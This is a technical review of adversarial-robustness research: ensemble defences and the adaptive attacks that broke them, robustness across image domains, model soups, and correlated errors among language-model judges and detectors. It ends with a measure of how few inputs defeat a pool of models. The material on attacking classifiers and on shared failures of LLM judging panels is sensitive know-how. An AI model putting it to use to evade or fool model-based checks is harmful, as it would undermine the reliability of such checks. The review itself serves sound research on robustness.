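Fort and Lakshminarayanan put several ensembles inside one network. Their defence first copies each 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour, enlarges the smaller copies to match the largest, and stacks them all into a single input. Fine adversarial patterns mostly average out in the small copies, so the attacker needs a pattern that works at several scales.

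The defence also collects predictions from many layers of the network instead of only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly indicated a dog. Attacks aimed at one group of layers (early, middle or late) had little effect on the other two. In this respect, the layers of one network resemble ensemble members with different weaknesses.

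A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It works in three steps:

- Subtract each predictor's highest score from all its scores, so that no predictor can dominate by giving large numbers.
- For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
- Take the median score for each class, or the third-highest when the predictors are layers of one network, and choose the class with the highest result.

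The next table applies the rule to invented scores for a picture of a dog, where an attacker has fooled one of three predictors.

| | Dog | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Predictor 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictor 3, fooled | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Plain average | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A plain average chooses "cat" because of one extreme score, while CrossMax still chooses "dog". In a test on ten separate networks at ε = 4/255, taking the median gave 4% robust accuracy, and adding both subtractions raised it to 22%.

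The full defence did far better. Without any adversarial training, its strongest version scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) under a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised models. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise, such as features of the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a further sign of robustness.

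#### What the adaptive attacks found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the released code and first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They retrained the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always find it, but the original attack did so only 60% of the time.

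Both the randomness and CrossMax had masked the gradient. The random changes to the input made the loss extremely uneven. CrossMax uses the median or third-highest score, which depends on whichever predictor currently holds that rank, so the gradient carries little information about the others, and a small step can put a different predictor in that rank. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had seen this switching as an advantage because it gives the attacker a moving target. The switching makes harmful changes to the input harder to find but doesn't remove them.

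Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial images on a copy of the model that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, then tested those images on the real defence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54.0% under a direct PGD attack and 32.6% on images made with the copy. Accuracy fell much further when they averaged out the randomness and searched more thoroughly.

| Model and test, ε = 8/255 where attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
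|---|---|---|
| Strongest version, original AutoAttack result | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Released version, unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Released version, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Released version, best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Leading adversarially trained model at the time, AutoAttack | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The adaptive results come from 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points, which is much smaller than the falls of 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. The recognisable changes turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Many robust models have gradients that people can interpret, but a model can have them without being robust.

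#### The error in the first re-evaluation

An earlier version of the re-evaluation had reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a coding mistake found during an attempt to reproduce that result. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore grow to about 16/255 after two rounds, 31/255 after four, and as much as 160/255 after 20.

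At 128/255, an attacker can already turn any image grey, so accuracy near zero under much larger changes did not measure the strength of the defence. The researchers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and corrected the attack. They also added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The figures of 10.9% and 13.6% come from this corrected version. To prevent a repeat, they saved the altered images from the corrected PGD attack and checked them with a separate program.

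Fort replied that the defence keeps "meaningful robustness" when attackers respect the limit. In a preliminary test, a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. But 20% is less than half the original claim and about half the score of the leading adversarially trained model. An independent attacker might also lower it. Zhang and colleagues could not check the strongest models because neither the models nor their training code was public.

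The model still classifies roughly one attacked image in eight correctly, a real gain over the ten-network ensemble, whose accuracy fell to about 0% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining robustness very small and Fort calls it non-trivial, and both descriptions fit that result.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, the audience classified two attacked images by choosing from a short list. Most people agreed with the model that a house had become a road and that the sea had become a mountain. If a change within 8/255 alters what people see, the usual measure is too strict. But two images and a short list of answers can't show how often this happens, and it would have to be very common to account for a fall of 34 or 51 points.

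### Error-correcting codes

Another kind of ensemble gives each network a different question. Developers assign every class a string of zeros and ones, called a codeword, and each network predicts one digit. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the combined answer. Here is a small example with six networks:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
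| Dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any two codewords differ in four places. If network 5 gets a cat wrong, the networks' combined output is 111010, which differs from "cat" in one place, from "dog" in three and from "horse" in five, so the ensemble still chooses "cat". In general, if any two codewords differ in at least *d* places, the ensemble can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

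The example also shows how such a code can waste networks. Networks 4, 5 and 6 answer the same questions as networks 1, 2 and 3 respectively, with the digits reversed. Networks 1 and 4, for example, both answer "cat or not". A change that fools one network in a pair is likely to fool the other.

Verma and Swami introduced this defence in 2019 and reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that its accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image plain grey. The calculation that combined the networks' outputs was numerically unstable and had masked the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations from the attack's calculation and searched more thoroughly for adversarial examples, accuracy fell below 5%.

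Philippon and Gagné argued that the networks in this ensemble were too similar because groups of four shared most of their layers. They built ensembles of 16 networks with different amounts of sharing and tested them with attacks that avoid the earlier numerical problem.

| Sharing of early layers | Unaltered images | Strongest attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four networks | 88.5% | 1.4% |
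| Pairs | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 85.8% | 26.4% |

This is the best evidence here that independence between members protects against an attacker who knows the design. Philippon and Gagné did not train these networks on attacks, and ordinary ensembles of up to 16 similar networks kept 0%. Adding networks did not help, as ensembles of 32 and 64 fully separate networks kept 25.0% and 23.6%. In the 16-digit code, any two questions differed for at least three of the ten classes, but in the 64-digit code two could differ for only one, so some networks had nearly the same task.

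The 26.4% may still be too high. Accuracy was 41.1% when the attack used only the image from its final step and 26.4% when it kept any successful image found along the way, so the search had often found a harmful change and then lost it. Philippon and Gagné don't mention repeated random starts or attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn, both of which had helped Tramèr and colleagues. Philippon and Gagné did check that accuracy falls to about zero at ε = 0.08, which makes severe masking less likely but doesn't rule out milder masking.

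Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.6%, with 80.7% on unaltered images, when each network trained on attacks against itself. Training on attacks against the whole ensemble gave only 34.2%, probably because such an attack can succeed by fooling only some of the networks, so the others learn little from it. Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train a single network of the same design, so it is unknown how much the codes add to adversarial training. In tests by Li and colleagues, which used a different network and attack, a network with ordinary PGD training classified 49.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

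### Attackers who cannot see the weights

Defenders can also reply that real attackers rarely have a copy of the model. A diverse ensemble might stop attackers who have to build adversarial examples on a substitute model, even though it fails against those with full access.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this on nine defences, including ADP and the original error-correcting codes. The attacker trained a substitute model on some or all of the defence's training data. In the stronger version, the attacker also sent images to the defence and used its predictions as training labels. Gradient masking does not prevent this attack, because the attacker calculates gradients on the substitute.

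On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network. The error-correcting codes also did worse, except when the attacker had only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ADP made almost no difference, and the codes raised accuracy by about seven points on average. Both methods are meant to make the members differ from one another, but protection here depends on how much the ensemble as a whole differs from the substitute, which will probably learn many of the same features if it is trained on the same data.

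A third ensemble, Buffer Zones, did much better. Each of its networks receives the image after a different secret transformation, and the ensemble rejects any image on which they disagree. In one test on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of attacks that failed by 66.7 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points, and it can be used only where rejecting an image is acceptable. Mahmood and van Dijk helped design it, so an independent test would be useful.

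Secrecy explains much of the success of some other defences too. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applied strong random transformations to images before an ordinary vision-and-language model received them. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models built to be robust, but the attacker knew only the model's weights and not about the transformations. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also uses random transformations, and it lost most of its measured robustness once attackers took them into account.

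Attacks transfer less between the members of newer ensembles. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports that its method, LOTOS, reduces this transfer and makes ensembles more robust to attackers without access to the weights. In *CEAR* (2026), attacks aimed at one member at a time succeeded against the ensemble 46% of the time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, compared with 60% for an earlier ensemble. These attacks are fairly weak, because an attacker who knew all the members could target them together.

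Keeping the weights private may not help if the method is public. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches a classifier. The researchers made adversarial images using one purifier and tested them on others based on filtering, compression or image generation. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with perturbations limited to ε = 4/255, half the usual limit. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so a fully private system should be harder to fool.

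Wang and colleagues point out that this also weakens defences that switch at random between several modules. The attacker doesn't need to know which module is in use if one altered image fools most of them.

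## Can a model be trained for new domains and attacks together?

Training on several domains gives almost no resistance to attack, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on new domains. The simplest way to combine them is adversarial training on several source domains, which only partly protects a model on unseen domains and still lowers its clean accuracy there. Researchers have tried to improve on this by treating attacks as domains, by transferring robust features between image domains, and by averaging networks that resist different attacks.

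### Treating each kind of attack as a domain

A network trained against one attack can remain weak against another, even if the attacks differ only in how the attacker's limit is measured. Besides the ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ limits, researchers use an ℓ₁ limit, which caps the sum of the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat this as a domain generalisation problem. Unaltered images form one domain, and the images produced by each attack form another. To check that attacks produce different distributions, they trained a classifier to tell which of nine attacks had altered a picture of an airplane. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

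The training objective, V-REx, is the average of the domain losses plus a penalty on their variance. Without the penalty, it is ERM with attacks as domains. The penalty should stop the network from doing well only against weak attacks.

Unlike the domains in PACS, these domains change during training, because an attack depends on the network's current weights. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain attacks, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight. If training turns one of those weights negative, the attacker must raise that input instead, and the old change now helps the classifier. Each training step therefore needs new attacks on every image, and the penalty equalises losses on domains that will soon change.

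In other areas of machine learning, shifting the training data can harm generalisation, so it was unclear in advance whether V-REx would help. Ibrahim and colleagues started training without the penalty and added it partway through. They used only accuracy on the training attacks to decide when to stop training, which kept the test attacks unseen.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and three attacks: PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, DeepFool, and Carlini–Wagner (CW). CW is designed to keep its changes small but has no fixed limit. They also added the penalty to MSD, an earlier defence that trains on a single attack combining ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ steps.

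In the table, "new attacks" are AutoAttack and stronger versions of PGD and DeepFool, which none of the networks trained on. "All attacks" adds the training attacks. In both columns, an image counts as correct only if every attack in the group fails. StAdv, which moves parts of the image slightly, is a separate test.

| Training | Clean | New attacks | All attacks | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with an ℓ∞ limit only | 80.8% | 28.9% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
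| Average over attacks | 80.0% | 16.9% | 14.2% | 4.0% |
| Average over attacks, with penalty | 76.8% | 27.9% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 27.4% | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| MSD, with penalty | 77.4% | 30.3% | 19.6% | 22.7% |

The penalty improved both multi-attack methods, but the gain over ordinary PGD training is less clear. On the new attacks, PGD training scored 28.9%, between the two penalised networks. The 6.6-point lead on all attacks comes mainly from CW, which the network trained with the average and penalty had seen in training and the PGD network had not. They scored 29.6% and 17.4% on it, respectively.

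The StAdv results are better evidence that the method generalises, because none of the networks had trained on that attack. Accuracy rose from 12.1% with PGD training to 31.8% with the method. A gain this large is unusual, since Li and colleagues had found that resistance to ℓ∞ attacks was almost unrelated to resistance to StAdv.

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points when added to the average over attacks and by 1.2 points when added to MSD. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by nine points, while accuracy under all attacks rose from 3.4% to 25.9%. Training on PGD, DeepFool and CW took about eight times as much computation as training on three versions of PGD.

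None of this protects specifically against new sources of images. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions, the network trained with the average and penalty scored 48.2%, while the PGD network scored 52.3%. These figures may be unreliable, because the undefended network scored only 21.8% and Yeo and colleagues' single network scored about 74% on the same benchmark. But in Li and colleagues' independent test, the method also did worse than ordinary PGD training on new data under attack.

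No one appears to have tested the method with an adaptive attack. The method leaves the network's design unchanged, so standard attacks can follow the gradients directly, and severe gradient masking is less likely than in the ensembles that later attacks broke. Still, a stronger setting of CW reduced every network's accuracy to 5.3% or less. Ibrahim and colleagues left that result out of the group scores because all the networks had failed.

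### Carrying robust features to another image domain

Other researchers study a single type of attack and try to make robustness to it carry over to new images. Most of them work on domain adaptation, where developers have unlabelled images from the target domain, so their results don't show whether robustness would carry over to an unseen domain.

Adversarial training is hard to use in adaptation because the attack normally needs the correct label to know which loss to increase. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by copying features from networks that are already robust. Their teachers are four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. At each step, training picks one teacher at random and compares its internal activations with those of the new network, called the student:

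$$L_{\text{RFA}}=\frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{l}\|G^{l}_{\text{teacher}}-G^{l}_{\text{student}}\|_F^2$$

Here *b* is the number of images in the batch, and each entry of the matrix *G*ˡ measures how similar a network's activations in layer *l* are for two of those images. If the teacher responds similarly to two dogs and differently to a dog and a car, the student should too, but it doesn't have to store the same information in the same place.

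This freedom matters because the student has already learned features of its own. On VisDA-2017, where the source images are computer renderings and the targets are real photos, the method reached 47.7% accuracy under attack, compared with at most 18.9% when the activations were matched one by one. The student also needs to start out slightly robust. With an ordinary pretrained student, accuracy under attack was 7.6%.

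#### The PACS test

Awais and colleagues also tested domain generalisation by training on three PACS domains and testing on the fourth. They used a ResNet-18 and added their method, robust feature adaptation (RFA), to DecAug, an existing domain generalisation method.

| Unseen domain | DecAug, clean | DecAug, attacked | With RFA, clean | With RFA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 77.9% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 23.2% |
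| Cartoon | 80.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 51.6% |
| Sketch | 78.9% | 2.2% | 76.0% | 62.8% |
| Photo | 94.6% | 0.2% | 94.6% | 40.0% |
| Average | 82.9% | 0.6% | 81.0% | 44.4% |

Average clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points, less than half the loss Alhamoud and colleagues measured with PGD training. RFA created no adversarial examples from PACS images, so the robustness must have come from networks trained on ImageNet photos. It carried over to sketches better than to photos, perhaps because sketches consist of strong lines that small changes can't easily hide.

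The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a limit of ε = 3, presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale. On VisDA-2017, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the attack had not stopped too early. But PGD can miss changes that other attacks find. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) tested RFA on OfficeHome. At ε = 16/255, its accuracy was 16.2% under PGD and 8.5% under AutoAttack. At a more usual limit of 4/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.5%. The PACS result comes from PGD alone, so it may also be too high.

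#### The bound behind TAROT

Yang and colleagues started from a mathematical upper limit on the error rate for attacked target images. Let *f* be the trained model and *f*\* a reference model that does well on both the source domain *S* and the target domain *T*. If an attack makes *f* misclassify a target image, at least one of the following must be true:

- *f*'s answer for the attacked image differs from *f*\*'s answer for the clean one.
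- *f*\* is wrong about the clean image.

The error rate under attack therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates of these two events. On clean source images, *f* and *f*\* can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Putting these facts together gives

$$R_T^{\text{attack}}(f)\;\le\;R_S(f)+\big[D_T^{\text{attack}}(f^*,f)-D_S(f^*,f)\big]+\lambda$$

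where *R* is an error rate, *D* is a rate of disagreement, and λ is the sum of *f*\*'s error rates on the two domains.

For example, suppose *f* gets 10% of clean source images wrong, and its predictions differ from those of *f*\* on 30% of attacked target images and 8% of clean source images. If *f*\* has error rates of 3% on the source and 5% on the target, the limit is 10% + (30% − 8%) + (3% + 5%) = 40%.

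In practice *f*\* is unknown, so training uses the model that makes the bracket largest. The full version also counts answers with a narrow margin as partly wrong. None of the terms requires attacking source images, which saves computation. Training cannot reduce λ, which is large when similar images have different labels in the two domains.

With finite data, the bound has further terms, including 2ε*L*/ρ, where ρ is the required margin and *L* limits how fast the network's output can change near a target image. Yang and colleagues measured *L* at about 1,000 for a closely related method on OfficeHome with ε = 8/255, which makes the term about 63/ρ. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ρ is above 63, and most correct answers would count as nearly wrong with a margin that wide. The bound is therefore more useful as a guide to designing a method than as a guarantee.

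#### Results on target and unseen domains

TAROT trains a network as follows:

- It starts from a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet.
- A separate network, adapted to the target domain without adversarial training, guesses a label for each target image.
- PGD uses these guesses to attack the target images, and the main network trains on the results.
- The main network also trains on clean, labelled source images. A second classifier looks for disagreement between the domains, and the features change to reduce it.

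As a baseline, Yang and colleagues used a simpler method consisting of the first three steps without the fourth. On OfficeHome with ε = 16/255, TAROT averaged 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack across the 12 pairs of source and target, and the baseline averaged 44.4%. The paper lists an average of 33.4% for SRoUDA, an earlier method, but SRoUDA's 12 separate results average 42.5%. Using the 42.5% figure, TAROT's lead over SRoUDA is about four percentage points instead of thirteen.

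The next table shows results on DomainNet for networks trained on labelled clipart and unlabelled photos. The networks did not see the last three styles in the table during training. The attack was AutoAttack with ε = 4/255.

| Domain | Baseline, clean | Baseline, attacked | TAROT, clean | TAROT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart (source) | 48.4% | 35.9% | 71.6% | 54.4% |
| Photos (target) | 43.6% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 31.7% |
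| Infographics | 10.7% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| Paintings | 24.4% | 11.5% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Sketches | 22.8% | 13.6% | 36.3% | 20.3% |
| Average of the three unseen styles | 19.3% | 10.2% | 27.4% | 13.5% |

TAROT did better in every domain, but its gain on unseen styles came from classifying more clean images correctly. Its correct answers were no harder to overturn, since 49% of them survived the attack, compared with 53% for the baseline.

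The baseline also never trained on the labelled clipart during this stage, which probably explains much of its weakness on clipart and similar styles. A baseline trained on the labelled images, but without alignment between domains, would show how much the alignment adds.

Adversarial training seems to hardly reduce clean accuracy on the target domain. On three OfficeHome tasks, adding it to the baseline left average clean accuracy at about 76.5% and raised accuracy under PGD from 2% to 69%. On Office-31, a set of images of office objects from three sources, TAROT scored 90.5% on clean images and 90.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

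These results would look worse on new images. In the usual tests on OfficeHome and Office-31, developers adapt a network to the same unlabelled images they later test it on, so it may have trained on attacked copies of the test images. With OfficeHome artworks as the source and photos as the target, 89% of TAROT's correct answers on the photos stayed correct under attack, compared with 74% on clipart and 68% on product pictures, neither of which it had trained on.

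Yang and colleagues tested TAROT with AutoAttack and four other standard attacks, none of them designed for this method.

#### Separating adaptation from adversarial training

*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines why simply adding adversarial training to domain adaptation works badly. When images from the target domain have no labels, the network can be trained to give the same answer for a clean image and its attacked copy. But it can meet this goal by changing a correct answer on the clean image to match a wrong one on the copy.

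The DART method first adapts an ordinary network to the target domain and freezes it. A second network then learns to match the frozen network's prediction for each clean image, both on that image and on an attacked copy. Because the first network is frozen, errors on attacked images can't corrupt its predictions. The baseline in the TAROT study likewise uses a fixed network to label the target images, but DART also makes the two networks' features match on clean images.

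On Office-31, an ordinary adaptation method called CDAN scored 88.2% on clean images and 34.7% under attack. Directly adding adversarial training lowered the clean score to 69.9% and raised the score under attack to 59.1%. DART scored 88.0% on clean images and 87.4% under attack.

The attack was too weak for the last figure to be reliable. When DART adapted CDAN from online product pictures to webcam pictures, it scored 94.1% on clean images and 94.7% under attack. A sound attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Undefended networks also did suspiciously well. One trained with MDD, another adaptation method, had 36.0% accuracy in this test but only 1.7% under the attack used by Awais and colleagues.

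### Mixing the weights of robust networks

The methods above fix the balance between different kinds of robustness during training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, let the developer adjust it afterwards. They adversarially train a network against one type of attack, then fine-tune copies of it against others. The final network is a weighted sum of their parameters:

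$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Ordinary model soups average networks that were all trained for the same task on clean images, whereas here each network is trained to resist a different attack. Fine-tuning them all from the same robust network keeps their parameters compatible, as a shared starting point does for ordinary soups. Starting from a network with no adversarial training doesn't work well, because a few epochs of fine-tuning are not enough to make it robust.

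On CIFAR-10, changing the weights shifted robustness smoothly from one type of attack to another without further training. The best soup had 42.0% accuracy when it had to classify each image correctly under ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks. A network trained on whichever of the three attacks was most effective on each image reached 47.2%, so joint training is better if the developer knows all the attacks in advance. The best soup contained only the ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ networks, which suggests that robustness to these two extremes also protects against most ℓ₂ attacks.

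Mixing can even improve robustness to a single attack. A soup with 90% of its weight on the ℓ∞ network and 10% on the copy fine-tuned for ℓ₂ resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the ℓ∞ network alone.

#### Choosing the mixture for a new kind of image

For new image domains, Croce and colleagues combined four vision transformers: one for each of the three attacks and one fine-tuned on clean images. They tried several hundred sets of weights on 1,000 labelled images from each test collection and kept the best. Some weights were negative, which moves the result away from a network. With weights of 1.4 and −0.4, for example, two networks combine into

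$$1.4\,\theta_1-0.4\,\theta_2=\theta_1+0.4\,(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet and three of its seven variants, followed by the average for all eight collections. The conflict images show one object's shape with another's texture, and the shape determines the correct answer. AdvProp is an earlier method that trains one network on clean and attacked images together.

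| Method | ImageNet | Renditions | Conflict images | Corrupted images | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 55.8% | 59.5% | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| AdvProp | 83.4% | 53.0% | 39.0% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Output ensemble of the four networks | 81.3% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| One soup for all collections | 82.5% | 53.8% | 38.5% | 66.8% | 59.5% |
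| A separate soup for each | 82.3% | 56.4% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 64.2% |

Adversarial training alone raised accuracy on renditions by almost eight points, although it had lowered clean accuracy on unseen PACS domains. This training may make a network rely more on shape and less on texture, which would also explain its 29-point gain on the conflict images. The best soups for those images gave the ordinary network a weight of −0.4, and Croce and colleagues suggest that the negative weight further reduced the influence of texture.

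The average for the separate soups depends heavily on the conflict images. Without them, the separate soups average 63.8% and AdvProp 63.2%. Croce and colleagues also chose the soup for the conflict images using the same 1,280 images they tested it on. A single soup for all eight collections scored slightly lower than AdvProp and the output ensemble, although the ensemble takes four times as much computation per prediction.

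Choosing a soup requires labelled examples from the new domain, so it is a form of adaptation. About 100 images were enough to choose a good one reliably. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same labelled images, for example to retrain their final layer.

Croce and colleagues measured the soups' resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using an improved version of PGD with 40 steps. They did not design an attack specifically for the soups, and no one else appears to have either. A soup is a single network with no added randomness or voting, so it lacks the parts that hid gradients in several broken ensembles.

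The soups chosen for new domains were not tested against attacks. On collections close to ImageNet, the best soups gave the ordinary network a weight of 0.8 or 1, which restored clean accuracy but probably removed much of the robustness. A developer who needs both accuracy and robustness could also attack the 100 labelled images, and choose the soup with the best combined accuracy on the clean and attacked versions.

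## Do separately built language models and detectors fail on the same inputs?

Image classifiers trained for the same task often share weaknesses, which limits the benefit of combining them. Language models from different companies might seem more independent, since each company chooses its own data and training methods. Developers rely on the models being independent when they ask several to vote on whether an answer is correct.

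### Shared mistakes without an attacker

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that 100 people chose most often was counted as correct.

The models' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.391. The correlation formula for ensembles implies that *k* such votes carry as much information as

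$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. For the nine models this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of 15 models. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in that test and in Kohli's three.

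| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Voting can still help, because a developer may not know in advance which model is best. On MNLI, the panel beat its average member by 4.5 percentage points. But Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy.

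In the law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't pick out the right answer when most of the other models agree on a wrong one.

Language models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15% of the error variance, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2.

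#### Choosing models from different developers

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

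Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each of two checkers accepts 25% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 13.0% to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but making both checkers modestly more accurate, so that each accepts 20% of false claims, reduces it more, to 9.8%.

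Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers labelled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, this share was slightly higher across families than within them.

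#### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models also don't show how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models each get half of the questions wrong, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest, so a majority vote is wrong 25% of the time. Or all three might be right on a quarter, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest, so the vote is wrong 75% of the time.

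*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all the models fail on the same question, because no method that picks one of their answers can succeed there. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, since such an error would count against every model.

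### How many inputs defeat a pool of models

An attacker can search for such shared failures deliberately. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, a study from October 2026, measures how many different inputs this takes. For a pool of *M* models, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V}\Big\{|V| \;:\; \text{the inputs in } V \text{ together defeat at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\Big\}$$

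Here *V* is a set of permitted variations on one input, such as slightly altered copies of an image, and |*V*| is the number of inputs in the set. The attacker must defeat a share 1 − δ of the models. A model counts as defeated if at least one input in *V* makes it fail.

The next table works out the measure for four models.

| What the attacker can find | SAR for defeating all four | SAR for defeating three |
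|---|---|---|
| One input that defeats every model | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| One input that defeats models 1, 2 and 3, and another that defeats model 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| One input that defeats models 1 and 2, and another that defeats models 3 and 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Four inputs that each defeat a different model | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

A low value means the models share weaknesses. A value of 1 is harder to interpret, because the value is also 1 by definition when no set of inputs defeats enough models.

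Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical for large models. The researchers instead searched for one input that defeated as many models as possible, set the defeated models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. This can miss better inputs, so the true minimum may be lower than the estimate.

#### Digit classifiers

The researchers first built three pools of 20 networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture too. The third pool had a clearly higher SAR than the others when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its SAR remained higher under larger changes.

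Variety may not be the only reason, because the networks in the most varied pool may also have been harder to fool individually. They were more accurate, averaging 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3% in the other pools, and most had a convolutional design that the other pools lacked.

In a second experiment, the varied networks trained on labels from one shared "teacher" network. The number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the networks' individual resistance to attack hardly changed.

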